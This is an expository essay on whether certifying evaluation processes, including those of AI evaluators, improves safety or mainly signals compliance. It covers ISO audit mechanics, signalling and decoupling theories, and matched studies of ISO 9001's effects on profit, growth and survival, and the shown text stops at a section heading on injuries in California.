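# Does certifying evaluation processes improve safety, or mainly signal compliance?

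## What certifying an evaluation process means and how its effect is measured

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, process, product or person meets stated requirements. Companies have held certificates for quality management, workplace safety, environmental management and information security for decades. Certifiers now offer similar certificates for how organisations build and test AI systems, and some schemes let the applicant choose which criteria apply. LNE, the French laboratory for metrology and testing, runs a scheme of this kind. Its *Certification of processes for AI* lists evaluation among the work it covers, along with design, development and maintenance.

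People who favour such certificates hope they will make AI safer. The certificates may do that, or they may go mostly to organisations that already tested carefully or are good at paperwork. Nearly all the evidence that could distinguish these possibilities comes from the older certificates, so it helps to know what a certifier checks and how researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the checking.

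### Who does what

The body that writes a standard usually does not check who meets it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, for example, publishes ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, but does not certify organisations itself. An organisation that wants a certificate applies to a separate certifier, whose auditors inspect the applicant. The applicant chooses the certifier and normally pays it.

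Accreditation bodies, often one per country, formally recognize certifiers and testing laboratories as competent and impartial. This recognition is called accreditation, though for hospitals the word means certifying the hospital itself. Accreditation of certifiers is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021), a short guide from the International Accreditation Forum, which was the accreditation bodies' world association until Global Accreditation Cooperation took over that role in January 2026. A certifier can therefore operate with nobody checking it, and ISO advises buyers that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable.

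The obvious weak point in certification is that the client pays the certifier. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certifiers of management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1), lists this payment as a potential threat to impartiality, along with auditors who review their own earlier advice, have grown too familiar with a client, or feel intimidated. A certifier must document such threats and show how it removes or reduces them, but the client still pays it.

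The audits follow a fixed cycle. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, explains it clause by clause. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the applicant's documented system, check that the applicant understands the standard, and look for signs that it has begun to audit itself. In stage 2, they interview staff on site, watch them work, and read a sample of the records. They write up each unmet requirement as a "nonconformity".

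A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. The applicant must fix any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but needs only a plan for fixing minor ones. If the certifier cannot verify the fix for a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The auditors return within twelve months of that decision and at least once every calendar year. The certificate expires after three years unless the holder passes a renewal audit.

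The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance and names the auditors early enough for the client to object, so auditors normally see an organisation that was expecting them. Auditors must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. This rule protects their independence but prevents them from helping the client in the most direct way, though most schemes let them note "opportunities for improvement". ISO states that an audit cannot guarantee full conformity because it relies on samples, and leaves responsibility for results with the client.

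### Processes, products and people

A certifier can examine how people work, what they produce, or the people themselves. Delaborde applies this distinction to AI in *AI Processes Certification*, a talk on the LNE scheme. Process certification checks whether the developer built, tested and maintained the system properly. Product certification checks whether the system behaves as required. This means testing the system, which Delaborde expects to be difficult because of cost, test methods and differences between sectors. Certifying a person confirms that someone who develops or uses AI is competent to do so.

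Each kind of certification has its own standard for certifiers. In addition to the one for management systems, there is ISO/IEC 17065 for products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17024 for persons. The kinds can overlap. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products processes and services* notes that a product scheme may combine tests of the product with a review of the supplier's quality system. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act.

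Testing laboratories have a different route, which matters here because an AI evaluator (a team or organisation that tests AI models or systems, inside or outside the developer) is in effect a testing laboratory. A laboratory can seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, which concerns its competence to test, or certification to ISO 9001, which concerns its management. ILAC (2005), the laboratories' counterpart to the IAF, complained in a letter to its members that customers kept asking laboratories for ISO 9001 certificates when they meant accreditation.

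ISO 9001 is the model for most of these schemes and the subject of much of the research. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for procedures and records but not a minimum level of performance. The final draft of the newest edition, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), has clauses on leadership, planning, staff competence, documents, design, suppliers, production, internal audits and the correction of failures. An organisation must work out what its customers and the law require, set its own quality objectives, monitor whether it meets them and act on the causes when it does not. Two factories with very different defect rates can both conform if each runs its system as the standard requires.

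According to *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a 2009 joint statement by IAF and ISO, a certified organisation is expected to consistently deliver what customers and regulators require. The statement adds that certification does not imply that the organisation's product is superior or that the product itself meets any ISO standard. A statement covering all management system standards replaced it in 2019.

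Almost every study of ISO 9001's effects concerns an older edition of the standard. The sixth edition came out in September 2026, and certificates to the 2015 edition remain valid until 30 September 2029, according to DNV's *ISO 9001 revision*, a certifier's guide to the change. The older studies are probably still largely relevant because the new edition keeps the same basic design, although it adds quality culture and ethical behaviour and separates risks from opportunities.

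A certificate for an evaluation process would be a document of the same family. Going by the items that Delaborde lists, it would attest that the evaluator:

- writes down its test protocol and metrics before relying on them;
- identifies what could bias the results;
- can repeat its measurements and reproduce its experiments;
- keeps the people who evaluate a system apart from those who develop it;
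- records what it found.

All of that is worth having, but none of it shows that the tested model is safe. Delaborde states explicitly that the LNE certificate does not certify the AI product. An evaluator could follow its protocol exactly and still miss a capability that later causes harm, because the protocol contains no test for it. An evaluator could also find and report a serious flaw, and the developer could release the model anyway.

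Certifying the process has one advantage over certifying the model, which is that the process lasts longer. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a blog series from a British government unit on responsible technology, observes that constantly changing software is hard to certify and that more detailed certificates tend to expire sooner. A certificate for one version of a model may be out of date at the next update. A sound test procedure can remain valid through many updates, although it too needs revision when models gain abilities its tests weren't designed to detect.

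### Selection, treatment and signal

"Does certification improve safety, or mainly signal compliance?" packs several questions into one, and they need different evidence.

If careful organisations seek certificates more often than careless ones, certified organisations will have better records even if the certificate changes nothing. This selection effect is the part of the gap between certified and uncertified organisations that existed before certification. There is good reason to expect one, since RTAU suggests that some organisations seek certification because of their values or brand, that the moderately interested need a market incentive, and that the least interested may need rules imposed from above. But selection need not favour careful organisations. Certificates can also bring the right to bid for contracts, as IAF and ISO mention, and a firm that applies for that reason may be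 no safer than firms that don't apply.

The treatment effect of certification is the change in outcomes it causes by changing the organisation that gets certified. For example, preparing for an audit might lead a factory to repair its machine guards, or an AI evaluator to discover that nobody can reproduce last year's results. For certifying an AI evaluator to have this effect, it would first have to improve the evaluator's tests, and the better tests would then have to change what developers build or release.

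A certificate's effect as a signal is the difference it makes to how buyers, insurers or regulators treat its holders, which researchers can look for in sales, prices or contracts won. In economics, signalling means taking a costly step that reveals a quality others cannot see, because the step costs better organisations less. A response from buyers does not prove that certification signals quality in this sense, since they may trust an uninformative certificate. They may also overlook a good one, and RTAU reports that some sustainability schemes achieved little because consumers did not recognise them.

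These can all be true of one certificate at the same time, and which of them matters depends on who is asking. A buyer choosing between two suppliers can make good use of a certificate that only selects. A government that wants to make the certificate compulsory needs it to work through treatment, because once everyone has to hold it, it no longer separates the careful from the careless. ISO equates the value of certification with "the degree of public confidence and trust" that an impartial assessment establishes, so a certificate could do very well by that measure without preventing any injuries.

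### Separating the effect from the head start

In an invented example, a researcher has injury rates for two groups of factories from before and after one group obtained a workplace safety certificate.

| Injuries per 100 workers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Uncertified plants | 6.2 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.7 | 2.0 | +0.3 |

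Comparing certified and uncertified plants only in the final year overstates the effect of certification. Certified plants have 2.0 fewer injuries per 100 workers that year, a third less than the others, but 1.7 of that gap existed before any plant was certified and so reflects selection. Looking only at certified plants also overstates the effect. Their injury rate fell by 0.5, but the rate at uncertified plants fell by 0.2 over the same period, perhaps because of newer machinery or a slack year with less overtime.

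Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing the change in one group with the change in the other. The certified plants' rate fell by 0.5 and the uncertified plants' by 0.2, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.3. The method assumes that without the certificate, the certified plants' rate would also have fallen by 0.2, to 4.3 rather than the actual 4.0.

In matching, the researcher pairs each certified plant with an uncertified one in the same industry, of similar size and with a similar past injury rate. Matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. Difference-in-differences handles unrecorded differences better, provided their effect on the injury rate is constant. Many researchers therefore combine the two, matching first and then comparing changes. But if a new manager who cares about safety repairs the machines and also applies for the certificate,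 even the combined method will attribute the effect of the repairs to certification.

The estimate of 0.3 depends on the two groups' rates having changed at the same pace before certification. If the certified plants' rate had already been falling by 0.5 in every earlier period of the same length, and the other group's by 0.2, then the certified plants' rate only continued its earlier trend, and the true effect is zero. Researchers check for this by comparing the groups over several earlier years. They also need to identify plants that applied after an unusually bad year, since their rates would probably have dropped back anyway.

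The choice of baseline can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Applicants prepare for months, and auditors expect a system to be in place by stage 1. If the researcher uses the year of certification as the baseline, the estimate leaves out some of the improvement because it happened earlier.

Injury reporting may change too, which is quite likely if the certificate requires better records. If the certified plants used to record nine injuries in ten and now record all of them, their true starting rate was 5.0, the true fall was 1.0, and the effect was 0.8. If instead supervisors began to discourage reports to protect their certificate, and the true final rate was 4.3, the effect was zero. Deaths and amputations are harder to hide than sprains, so they are a more trustworthy measure, but they are also much rarer.

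Firms that close and drop out of the data cause a subtler error. Suppose the uncertified group had ten plants of equal size, and one with a rate of 8.0 went out of business, leaving nine with an average of 6.0. The group's entire improvement of 0.2 came from losing that plant. No surviving plant became safer, so the right estimate of the certificate's effect is 0.5. If the worst certified plants had closed instead, the error would have made the certificate look more effective than it was.

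Finally, chance can hide a small effect. In twenty certified plants with 100 workers each, an effect of 0.3 injuries per 100 workers a year amounts to six injuries, out of roughly eighty. Chance alone would often change that total by about nine, so a study needs hundreds of plants or many years of records to detect an effect this small.

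## Why a certificate can be informative without improving anything

A certificate can identify careful organisations without changing them, and the usual explanation comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that employers might sensibly pay educated workers more even if education taught them nothing useful.

### Sorting the careful from the careless

In Spence's example, some workers produce twice as much as others, but employers can't tell which ones until after hiring them. Education doesn't change how much anyone produces, but less productive workers need twice as much money, time and effort, taken together, to get the same amount of it. If employers pay double to anyone with enough education, and set the required amount neither too low nor too high, the more productive workers will find it worth getting and the others won't. Employers then see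 that educated workers produce more, so they keep the pay rule. Spence calls this self-confirming arrangement an equilibrium.

A certificate can show buyers which organisations are careful without making any of them more careful. Suppose buyers will pay 100 more to a careful organisation than to a careless one, but cannot tell them apart. Getting certified costs a careful organisation 20, since it already keeps most of the records that auditors ask for. It costs a careless one 120, because it has to produce procedures and records that its staff will use only for the audit. If buyers assume that certified organisations are careful, the certificate brings in 100. Careful organisations then gain 80 by certifying, while careless ones would lose 20, so only the careful certify and the certificate identifies them perfectly. No organisation has improved, so the whole difference in care between certified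 and uncertified organisations is a selection effect.

Providing this information can leave organisations worse off on average. If half of all organisations are careful and there are no certificates, buyers pay every organisation 50 more than they would pay one they knew to be careless. With certificates, careful organisations get 80 more than that baseline after costs and careless ones get nothing extra, an average of 40. If 90 organisations in 100 are careful, even the careful ones lose, because they would have received 90 without certificates. None of them can drop out alone, since buyers would assume it was careless. A more burdensome certificate, costing careful organisations 40 and careless ones 240, would sort them no better. Spence grants that sorting can still be worth paying for if it gets the right people into the right jobs, and the same might be true when a buyer needs careful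 suppliers for dangerous work.

Now suppose that audits become lenient, and a careless organisation can pass at a cost of 40. Half of all organisations are still careful. If a certificate is worth 100, a careless organisation would gain 60 by getting one, so the careless apply too. Buyers soon find that only half of the certified organisations are careful, and they will now pay a certified organisation just 50 more than one they believe to be careless. But if buyers believe that every uncertified organisation is careless, a premium of 50 is still enough to make every organisation want a certificate.

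| Gain from certifying | Careful organisation | Careless organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict audits | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Lenient audits | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, because every organisation has it. But they would pay an uncertified organisation 50 less, so organisations spend an average of 30 each on certification, even though prices would be the same if it did not exist. Spence found that the same can happen in hiring, where employers can go on requiring a qualification that conveys no information. Buyers have no chance to correct their low opinion of uncertified organisations, because there are none left to observe.

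Certification still costs careful organisations less than careless ones in this case, at 20 against 40. Spence's model requires this cost advantage, but it isn't enough to make a certificate informative. Passing must also cost careless organisations more than the certificate earns them. That depends heavily on how hard the auditors look, since a fee that both kinds of organisation pay doesn't separate them.

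Some certificates also give buyers only a little information. If only 30 organisations in 100 are careful, a certificate that everyone held would be worth 30, which is less than the 40 it costs a careless organisation, so some careless organisations don't certify. The market settles when 45 of the 70 careless organisations certify. Then 30 of the 75 certified organisations are careful, so the certificate is worth 40 and the remaining careless organisations would gain nothing by getting one.

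Spence's employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs. But a buyer relying on a safety certificate may wait many years for an accident, and plenty of careless organisations will not have one in that time, so a mistaken belief in certificates could last much longer than a mistaken belief in diplomas. Spence also assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A company that has supplied the same customer for ten years has a reputation, so its certificate should matter less to that customer than a newcomer's would. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification works as a signal when the seller buys it, but not when the buyer does.

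### How little a certifier needs to reveal

Audits may be lenient because certifiers are careless or pressured by clients, but even an honest certifier may prefer an uninformative certificate because it can be more profitable. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors. The seller knows the quality of the goods and cannot change it. The certifier can discover the quality and never lies about it, but it decides in advance how much to publish and charges everyone the same fee. Buyers know how much the certifier has chosen to publish and pay what they expect the goods to be worth. Lizzeri found that in such markets the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

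In a hypothetical market, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and sellers have no other use for their goods. If the certifier publishes the exact quality, sellers of poor goods will not pay for certification. The most profitable fee is then 25. Sellers with quality above 50 buy the certificate, the rest sell uncertified at their average quality of 25, and the certifier earns 12.5 per seller in the market. If the certifier instead publishes only who has paid, and buyers assume the worst of anyone who hasn't, certified goods sell for the average price of 50 and uncertified goods for 0. Every seller will then pay a fee of almost 50. The certifier earns four times as much by revealing nothing about quality, and it takes nearly all the value in the market. If some goods are worth more to their owners than to any buyer, the certifier also needs a low pass mark to keep those goods out.

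This result depends on the flat fee. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that charges more for better grades can make the same profit while publishing everything. With a flat fee, it has to group weak sellers with strong ones so that all of them will pay. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees, to remove the temptation to sell good ratings. In the paper's model, which leaves out that temptation, flat fees give buyers less information.

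How much of this applies to management system standards is debatable. ISO made ISO 9001 pass or fail, so a certifier can only decide how thoroughly to audit, whereas Lizzeri's certifier always discovers the truth. Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Real certifiers might instead compete by being lenient with clients, which his model excludes. Corrao, another economist, finds that a certifier that relies on what firms report does better with grades more detailed than pass or fail. Such a certifier seems closer to an auditor who mostly reads the client's own records.

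A pass/fail certificate does not prove that anyone wants to keep buyers uninformed. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) model sellers who do not yet know their own quality. The certifier charges so much for a very precise certificate that only some sellers buy it. A cruder certificate can leave the market better informed because more sellers get it and show it. Asseyer and Weksler suggest that this may be why ISO 9001 is so much coarser than a credit rating. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) argue that a market can also arrive at pass/fail certificates because sellers choose what to disclose. According to *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018), certifiers that award pass/fail labels typically have exact test results but keep them confidential.

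### Looking like a proper organisation

The buyers in these models work out what a certificate is worth, but real buyers may just feel that a respectable supplier ought to have one. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, built a theory on this kind of expectation ten years before ISO 9001 existed.

Some sociologists argue that society comes to regard certain departments, job titles and procedures as things that any responsible organisation has. They call these expectations myths because people take their value for granted without checking the results. An organisation that meets them finds it easier to get loans and customers and is more likely to survive, whether or not its work is any better, while one that ignores them looks negligent. In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking signs regardless of whether anyone enforces them.

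But expectations are general, so following the official procedure to the letter often gets in the way of particular tasks. Expectations can also contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan think organisations deal with this by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff work much as they did before. Later researchers also call it symbolic adoption. An organisation that does this has good reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between its formal structure and its work. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and governments often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. This can happen without anyone lying, and staff may work hard in good faith to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall.

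They expect decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate someone. An AI evaluator is probably more like the school, since years may pass before anyone discovers a danger that its tests missed.

A certificate that everyone holds and that gives buyers no information would fit either Spence's theory or Meyer and Rowan's, but the theories differ on what buyers believe. In Spence's theory, buyers know that a certified organisation is only average and pay accordingly, while in Meyer and Rowan's they trust the certificate and may well overpay. Spence's theory also implies that careful organisations would welcome a cheap inspection that set them apart from careless rivals, whereas Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to resist inspection. Because a certificate can bring legitimacy even if it is equally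 easy for everyone to get, applicants might be no safer than other organisations to begin with, which could not happen if the certificate were an informative signal of safety.

### When effort follows the audit

Certification could also make safety worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

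In the main version of the model, an employee divides attention between tasks, and the personal cost depends only on the total. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the effort on each task, B is the benefit to the employer, C is the cost to the employee and α is the set of bonuses. The last term is the cost of making a cautious employee's pay depend on noisy measurements, with r standing for the dislike of risk and Σ for the noise. The employee chooses t after seeing the bonuses, and this creates the problem. A larger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. The employer could restore the balance by rewarding the others too, but only if it can measure them. So the harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be on the measurable one. Sometimes the best contract is a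 fixed wage with no bonus at all, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without one.

An organisation that wants a certificate is in a similar position, with the certificate as its bonus. Suppose an evaluation team spends 30 hours a week looking for new ways a model could fail and 10 hours documenting its tests. An auditor can easily check the documents but can hardly judge how imaginative the search was. To prepare for the audit, the team moves 10 hours from searching to documenting. Its audit results improve, but it finds fewer failures.

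This harm depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If better documents help the team see what it has not yet tested, the extra paperwork may be worth the time it takes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The team could hire someone to keep the records so that the testers don't have to. From outside, this would look much like symbolic adoption, in which one office produces the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before, but here the separation protects the time spent on testing.

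### How certification could improve the work

Spence's example and Lizzeri's model both hold quality fixed, so neither could show an improvement. When organisations can change their quality, a certificate that buyers reward gives them a reason to improve it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, find that a certifier leads sellers to provide higher quality, though less than they would if buyers were fully informed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that the certifier has to reveal some information for this to work, because producers have no incentive to invest in quality that buyers never hear about.

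In the earlier example, whether certification improves organisations depends on how strict the audits are. If a careless organisation could become careful for 60, improving and getting certified would cost it 80 in total, including 20 for certification. Under strict audits, this is less than the 100 that the certificate brings in and less than the 120 it would cost to pass while staying careless, so the organisation improves. Under lenient audits, it can pass for 40 without improving, so it stays careless. Strict audits therefore produce better organisations as well as better information. But if all the careless organisations improve, everyone ends up certified, as they do under lenient audits, so you can't tell from the number of certificates whether organisations have improved.

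Procedures might also improve the work even if no buyer ever saw the certificate. A factory that starts logging its injuries may discover that eight of last year's twelve hand injuries happened at the same press, which no supervisor had noticed because each had seen only one or two. A rule on corrective action requires someone to fix the press and check that the fix worked, and the next audit gives them a deadline. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions on what people may do can replace rewards when performance is hard to assess, which offers some support for rules of this general kind. Keeping developers out of the evaluation of their own system is one such restriction, and it works without anyone measuring how biased they would have been.

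Even if these procedures are useful, organisations may wait for a certificate before adopting them because managers may not know what better records would show them. In safety, organisations may also save little by preventing harm, since much of it falls on workers, patients or the public. A more serious problem is that records don't fix anything by themselves, and staff can fill them in during the week before the audit. The organisations with the most to gain from basic procedures are the disorganised ones, and strict audits make certification most expensive for them. Voluntary certificates may therefore go mainly to organisations that need the procedures least.

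### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts differ in what researchers should find before and after certification, and in where else they could look for evidence.

| Account | Before certification | After certification | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative signal (Spence) | Applicants are already safer | Safety does not change | The safety gap shrinks if audits become easier to pass |
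| Symbolic adoption (Meyer and Rowan) | Applicants need not be safer | Documents change and daily practice does not | Holders look alike on paper, differ in practice and avoid inspection |
| Profit-seeking certifier (Lizzeri) | Almost everyone can meet the standard | Quality does not change | Certifiers reveal more when they have competitors |
| Diverted effort (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | No clear prediction | Audited work improves and unaudited work gets worse | The damage is greatest where both compete for the same people's time |
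| Incentive to improve (Albano and Lizzeri) | Some applicants are careless | Safety improves | Improvement is greater where buyers reward the certificate |
| Useful procedures | Some applicants lack basic procedures | Safety improves, perhaps before the audit | Organisations that follow the standard without certifying improve as well |

An experiment on buyers could distinguish Spence's account from Meyer and Rowan's. Researchers would show every buyer a supplier's full safety record but tell only half of them that the supplier is certified. If the certificate matters only as a signal of safety, as in Spence's account, both groups should be equally willing to buy. If it also brings legitimacy, as Meyer and Rowan's account implies, the buyers who know about it should be more willing. Meyer and Rowan proposed a similar test of whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included econometric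 projections.

Audit results are weak evidence for any of the accounts, because a fall in nonconformities could mean that an organisation has become safer, that it has learned to write better documents, or that it has moved effort away from work the auditors do not check. Outcomes that the certifier neither sees nor rewards are more informative, especially if researchers had data on them before any organisation applied for certification.

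Two of the accounts can also be true of the same certificate, and their effects can cancel out. If certification helps disorganised applicants but distracts well-run ones, a study that reports only the average change could show no effect.

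## What matched comparisons show about ISO 9001

Because certificates are dated, researchers can compare a firm's accounts, payroll or injury claims from before and after certification. The better studies of ISO 9001 pair each certified firm with a similar uncertified one and compare how the two change. They mostly find that certified firms do better afterwards, usually in profit, growth or survival. There is much less evidence on injuries, and hardly any on whether products improved. Many of the studies refer to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.

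### Certified firms were ahead before they applied

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) followed manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. Two years before their first certification, the firms' operating profit averaged 15.7% of assets, compared with 12.7% for uncertified firms of similar size in the same industries. Comparing the two groups only after certification would therefore have attributed to certification a difference of three percentage points that already existed. A study of Basque firms by Heras, Dick and Casadesús, which Corbett and colleagues cite, found that profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable as a result.

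Firms that adopt ISO 9001 also differ somewhat in safety beforehand from those that don't. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used claims under workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for workplace injuries, to estimate what made California firms more likely to adopt the standard in a given year. Among firms of similar size in the same industry and region, those whose staff did more dangerous jobs were less likely to adopt. Firms with higher past injury costs were also slightly less likely to adopt, though the number of past injuries made no clear difference.

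So a buyer who knew nothing else about two Californian firms could have learned a little about their safety from the certificate, even if certification had not changed either firm. Most of that information would have been about the type of work each firm did, which the buyer could probably see anyway.

### Profit and costs

Corbett and colleagues linked a registry of 21,482 certified American sites to the accounts of listed companies. Those accounts covered 7,238 manufacturers, of which 1,103 got their first certificate between 1990 and 1997. Of these, 554 had complete enough records and a suitable match under every matching method the researchers tried.

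In the main analysis, a match had to be in the same industry and have between half and twice the certified firm's assets. Its return on assets (operating profit before depreciation, divided by assets) had to be within a tenth of the certified firm's. Preparing for certification takes 6 to 18 months, so the researchers matched firms on their accounts from two years before the year of the certificate. This avoids the mistake of treating improvements made during the preparation as part of the starting point. They then calculated, for each pair,

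abnormal change = change at the certified firm − change at its match

which is difference-in-differences, one pair at a time.

| Period, in years from certification | Average abnormal change in return on assets (percentage points) | Certified firms |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 (before matching) | +0.7 | 405 |
| −2 to −1 | +0.6 | 554 |
| −1 to 0 | +1.5 | 554 |
| 0 to +1 | −0.3 | 363 |
| +1 to +2 | +0.4 | 233 |
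| +2 to +3 | −0.5 | 147 |

Only the rise in the year of certification is clearly larger than chance would produce. That rise seems to have lasted, since three years later the certified firms' return on assets had risen 3.9 points more than that of their matches, a gap equal to a quarter of the certified firms' starting level.

That last figure, 3.9 points, covers only the 147 firms with records that long. The accounts end in 1997, so all of these firms must have certified by 1994. The yearly changes in the table, which include many later certifiers, add up to a gain of only 1.7 points from the matching year onwards. The firms with the longest records must therefore have gained more than the rest, so 3.9 points is probably too much to expect from a typical certificate, even one from the 1990s.

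The estimated gain also depends heavily on the choice of matches. Corbett and colleagues tried six methods, using single firms or groups of firms and matching on profit, size or both. The average gain after three years ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points. All six estimates were positive and larger than chance would easily explain, but a study using only one method could have reported any of them.

In the main analysis, the certified firms' returns rose by 0.7 points more than their matches' in the year before the matching. Five more years at that pace would produce 3.7 points, so an existing trend could account for nearly the whole effect. But when the researchers compared each certified firm with a group of similar firms instead of a single one, the earlier trend disappeared and the gain was still 4.1 points. A steady trend would also have continued after certification, but the yearly gains mostly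 stopped.

Another possibility is that the matches were chosen in an unusually good year for them. Certified firms were more profitable than most, so their matches had to be highly profitable too, and some would have been so by luck. When those matches' profits fell back, the certified firms would look successful by comparison. Some of the results fit this explanation, since many certified firms' returns hardly rose while their matches' returns fell substantially. Matching on size alone avoids the problem. Certified firms then start with higher profits than their matches, so if some of those profits were due to luck, the certified firms should lose ground. Instead, they gained 2.3 points against groups of firms and 5.8 against single firms.

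So profits at certified firms probably did improve relative to profits elsewhere, but it is harder to say that certification was the reason. Corbett and colleagues also tried a statistical model that predicts which firms will certify and uses those predictions to correct for selection. It predicted certification very poorly, which suggests that firms apply for reasons that don't show up in their accounts. For example, a firm might apply because it has a new head of manufacturing, who might well raise profits with or without a certificate.

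The researchers think an effect this large probably had other causes as well. They suggest that some firms have a capacity for good management that certification brings out, and that the same standard does little for firms without it. If that is right, the effect of certification depends on which firms choose it. The firms that apply would benefit most, and making everyone else get certified would produce less than the average gain in the study.

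### Better work or better-informed buyers

Higher profits could come from lower production costs, which would support the view that procedures improve the work, or from buyers preferring certified suppliers. Corbett and colleagues favour the first explanation. Three years after certification, production costs, which had started at 63% of sales, had fallen by 3.3 percentage points more than at the matched firms. Sales also grew faster at certified firms on average, but a few firms accounted for most of the difference. The median advantage was only 5 percentage points over the whole period, which could easily be chance.

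The cost figure is weaker evidence of better production than it looks, because it depends on prices. If a certificate let a firm charge 5% more for the same goods, its costs would fall from 63% of sales to 60% without any change in production. But part of the improvement came in the year before the firm was certified. That part more likely came from changes in how the firm worked, though not necessarily from changes the standard required.

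Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, tested the signalling explanation more directly. They followed American factories over eleven years and found that certified factories grew faster after certification. That result alone could mean either that the factories had improved or that buyers had noticed the certificate.

Terlaak and King made two further comparisons to test whether growth came from better operations or from the certificate's value as a signal. If it came from better operations, the growth advantage should shrink or disappear after adjusting for measured operational improvements. They found that these improvements did not account for the growth. If the certificate worked as a signal, it should help most where buyers find it hard to learn about suppliers in other ways, and they found that growth was greater where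 buyers had more difficulty getting information.

Spence's theory predicts this, but the result doesn't prove it. Operations can improve in ways that the data miss, such as fewer late deliveries. Buyers might also routinely demand certificates from suppliers they don't know, without believing that certified suppliers are any better. The result would then fit Meyer and Rowan's account about as well as Spence's. Corbett and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the study, call its findings on sales only partly consistent with signalling.

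Other evidence from the stock market is consistent with Terlaak and King's. Corbett and colleagues report that Docking and Dowen found that small American firms' share prices rose when they announced their first certificate, while larger firms' did not. Investors already know a lot about large companies, so they learn less from a certificate. This might also explain why sales growth was so uneven in a sample of listed companies, many of which were well known to their customers before certification.

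If the growth comes from signalling, much of it is probably business taken from uncertified rivals. That may be an excellent reason for one supplier to get certified, but it isn't evidence that requiring every supplier to do so would increase total sales or improve their products.

### Survival, jobs and pay

Levine and Toffel's firms came from many industries and were much smaller than the listed manufacturers. A typical adopter had about 25 employees and annual sales of about $3 million. For each firm and year, Levine and Toffel estimated the probability that the firm would adopt ISO 9001, known as a propensity score. They based it on the firm's region and industry, the danger of its work, and its average sales, payroll, headcount, pay, injuries and injury costs over the previous two years. They measured danger from the insurance rate for each type of job. They used the scores to match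 each adopter with a firm that had not adopted, which gave them 471 pairs for most outcomes.

The pairs were similar in most respects, including sales growth over the preceding period, which was about 21% for adopters and 20% for their matches. Any later difference in sales growth was therefore not just the continuation of an earlier one.

Levine and Toffel report that, after adoption, sales, employment, payroll and average annual earnings grew faster at surviving adopters than at surviving non-adopters. The sales finding agrees with Terlaak and King's. The earnings finding contrasts with the view of critics who often expect procedures to make work more routine and less skilled, which should lower pay. But average earnings here are payroll divided by headcount, so they can rise because the same people are paid more, because they work longer hours, or because the firm hires engineers.

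Most strikingly, an adopter's risk of going out of business in a given year was about 95% lower than its match's, according to a model that Levine and Toffel fitted to 1,244 firms. The estimate is imprecise because only 47 pairs included a firm that closed by 2003, but even the smallest reduction in its range is about 75%.

A quality certificate is unlikely to prevent nineteen closures in twenty. A more plausible explanation is that owners who expect to close next year don't spend this year writing procedures and paying auditors. Levine and Toffel checked for this using two credit ratings, one of which measures how promptly a firm pays its bills. Adopters and their matches had almost the same ratings, and the ratings did not predict which firms would adopt, so visible financial trouble is an unlikely explanation. But the decision to get certified also depends on what the owner expects to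 happen, and matching firms on their pasts doesn't account for an owner who plans to retire or has just learned that the firm's main customer is leaving.

The closures also affect the other results because more of the uncertified firms dropped out of the data. Adopters' growth was therefore compared with growth at the uncertified firms that did well enough to stay open, which probably makes the certificate's effect on sales look smaller than it was. The bias in the injury results could go in either direction.

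### Injuries in California

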